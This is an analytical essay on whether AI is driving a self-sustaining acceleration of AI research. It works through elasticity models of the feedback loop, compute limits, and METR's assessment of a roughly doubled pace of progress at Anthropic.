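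With the median values and a pα of 0.3, the doubling time of software efficiency falls from three months to 11 days when AI replaces the researchers. But r drops below 1 after only six doublings, when progress is about 13% faster than it was right after that jump. Software efficiency doubles about 22 times in the first year, equivalent to nearly three years of total progress. Most of the acceleration therefore comes from the initial jump, and the feedback mainly keeps progress from slowing down soon afterwards.

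Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that smooth trends leave out the possibility that AI might discover a radically new paradigm or that the current one might stop yielding progress, so both extremes are more likely than the simulation implies. Random breakthroughs also widen the range of outcomes. If λ rises eightfold to 4 a year and then stays there, the worked example's breakthroughs add an average of 2 orders of magnitude in the first year, with a standard deviation of 1.4.

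### Measuring the loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start with a baseline model in which people and AI both improve algorithms, and better algorithms make AI more capable. They describe each link by an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. With training compute and human labour held fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

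(response of new improvements to A) + (response of new improvements to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to A) > 1

In the notation used here, the first term is 1 − β. If AI labour grows in proportion to A, the product is pα, so the condition is again pα > β.

To estimate the strength of the loop, they rearrange the condition into three factors whose product must exceed 1:

1. How fast algorithms improve relative to research effort. They assume that both triple every year, so this factor is 1.
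2. How much research effort rises for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is the unknown.
3. How many index points a lab gains when it multiplies effective compute by about 2.7. They estimate 6.5.

The loop sustains its own acceleration if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

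The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In 2026, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. That works out to a 9% increase in productivity with each point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seems to be getting stronger.

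The conclusion depends heavily on the first factor. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, while research effort only triples, the factor is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% estimate would exceed. But research effort may be growing much faster than that, which would make the factor smaller and the threshold higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

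AI's help with research could double a lab's pace of algorithmic progress without setting off a self-sustaining acceleration. At 9% a point, the product of the three factors is about 0.56, which is below the threshold. If human and computing inputs to research keep growing at the same rates, the feedback makes long-run algorithmic progress 1 / (1 − 0.56) = 2.3 times as fast as it would be without AI.

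An acceleration can also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" because AI will probably help with some parts of training more than others. For example, if agents can improve only a step that uses half of the training compute, they can at most double overall efficiency. Progress then slows unless they can improve the other steps too.

The agents might also get better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work, because algorithms are relatively easy to test and many economically useful tasks have no quick test of success. In that case, λ would rise, but each breakthrough would add less to the abilities forecasters care about.

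### A loop with fixed compute

Speed-ups that grow with compute could stop the loop for another reason. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues compare two formulas for AI capability. The first is the usual definition of effective compute, A × C. The second is an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them:

capability = min(A, C) × C

If C is fixed at 100 units, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability in both formulas. Raising A further to 1,000 multiplies capability by ten in the first formula but adds nothing in the second. Under the second formula, agents that made excellent discoveries would have to wait for bigger computers before they could use their discoveries.

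The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so the first formula can't fully describe past progress. But this finding doesn't show that the second formula is close to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because labs kept buying larger ones, and few people look for algorithms that nobody can afford to run. If so, agents on a fixed number of chips might look for methods that suit those chips, and the loop could continue for longer than past data imply.

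Better AI can also relax the limit by bringing in more revenue, which pays for more chips. This second loop is slower than the one in software because a lab needs time to raise money and build data centres.

### A doubling of progress at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's data on benchmark scores, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

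Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other labs' models. METR judges that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, though it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The figure could exaggerate the change because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

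METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. If compute kept growing at the same rate, algorithms must have accelerated by more than the total did. Applied to the worked example, with breakthroughs of the same average size, METR's range implies:

| Overall pace relative to before | Breakthroughs a year | Time to the five-order threshold at that pace (years) |
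|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| 1.3 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 2.0 |

A near-doubling of overall progress therefore requires about four times as many breakthroughs. Better data or larger breakthroughs could also explain part of the change. The calculation also assumes that every index point represents the same increase in effective compute.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a big research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. That is too strong a claim about breakthroughs, because reasoning models sped up progress on Epoch AI's index for at least 21 months. A single advance that opened up a new use for compute could therefore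 also explain a year of fast progress at Anthropic.

Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said publishing the causes of the acceleration would give rivals a roadmap. The secrecy is understandable, but it leaves the 80% figure resting mainly on METR's judgement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team disagreed on some points.

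The public evidence on productivity is weak. In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gives these answers little weight, because people answered quickly and a gain for one person doesn't carry over to the whole company. The company's progress has only doubled, so the remaining human work, experiments or exaggeration must account for the difference.

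METR also found that agents mostly assisted people and couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the main stages of training on their own. This limits the loop, because the work people still do takes as long as before. In Kwa's timeline model, automating a share f of research tasks multiplies effective labour by 1 / (1 − f). Automating the first half of the tasks doubles it, and so does going from 80% to 90%. If METR is right that autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role, further automation could matter far more than the automation so far.

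### Whether the acceleration will continue

Anthropic has set itself a warning threshold, which is crossed when AI makes overall progress twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed it, but that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has crossed it and warns that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

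The shrinking waits can produce such a short forecast. Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in the past year. If the next two years' worth took six months, and each two years' worth after that took half as long as the one before, the waits would add up to one year. One doubling is hardly enough to establish that pattern, and a loop below the self-sustaining threshold could also have produced that doubling.

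*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three stages: better AI provides more research labour, labour adds to total research effort, and effort produces better AI. Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. The evidence changed his view of the second stage less. The pace of progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps. But compute could still cap progress at several times today's pace, and a doubling is too small to test that. He also raised his estimate of the third stage slightly, because some of the acceleration seems to have come from progress getting easier.

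METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Davidson concludes that a self-sustaining acceleration has become more likely but could still fail to happen. This seems fair, especially since Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

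### A sudden run of discoveries

The arrival rate could also jump. In the post that published OpenAI's loss record, the company's scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that research on pretraining could change as abruptly as mathematics did. OpenAI had tested its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year before one of them suddenly began to solve long-standing questions one after another. He thinks a similar rapid series of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, because deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years. For this to happen, AI would only need to become very good at one part of AI development, not automate all of it.

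The main objection to Pachocki's forecast, which he partly concedes, is that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. For example, the correction to Kaplan's scaling rule was a simple insight that researchers had missed, but they had to train many models to establish it.

Suppose that finding the idea takes 18 months of the two-year wait for a breakthrough in the worked example, and testing it takes the other six. An AI that found ideas instantly would raise the arrival rate from 0.5 to 2 breakthroughs a year, and further improvements in finding ideas would not raise it any more. Labs could go faster if they had enough chips to test many ideas at once, or if most ideas needed only small tests. Barnett's evidence that many innovations need little compute gives Pachocki's argument some support, although it leaves out most tests at scale.

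So far, agents have been better at tuning known methods than at finding new ones, as in Prime Intellect's NanoGPT experiment. That result may be a poor guide to the next generation of models, since Pachocki argues that the change in mathematics came suddenly. If, one year from now, λ rose from 0.5 to 2 per year, the worked example would cross its threshold after 3.6 years with average luck, instead of 5.9.
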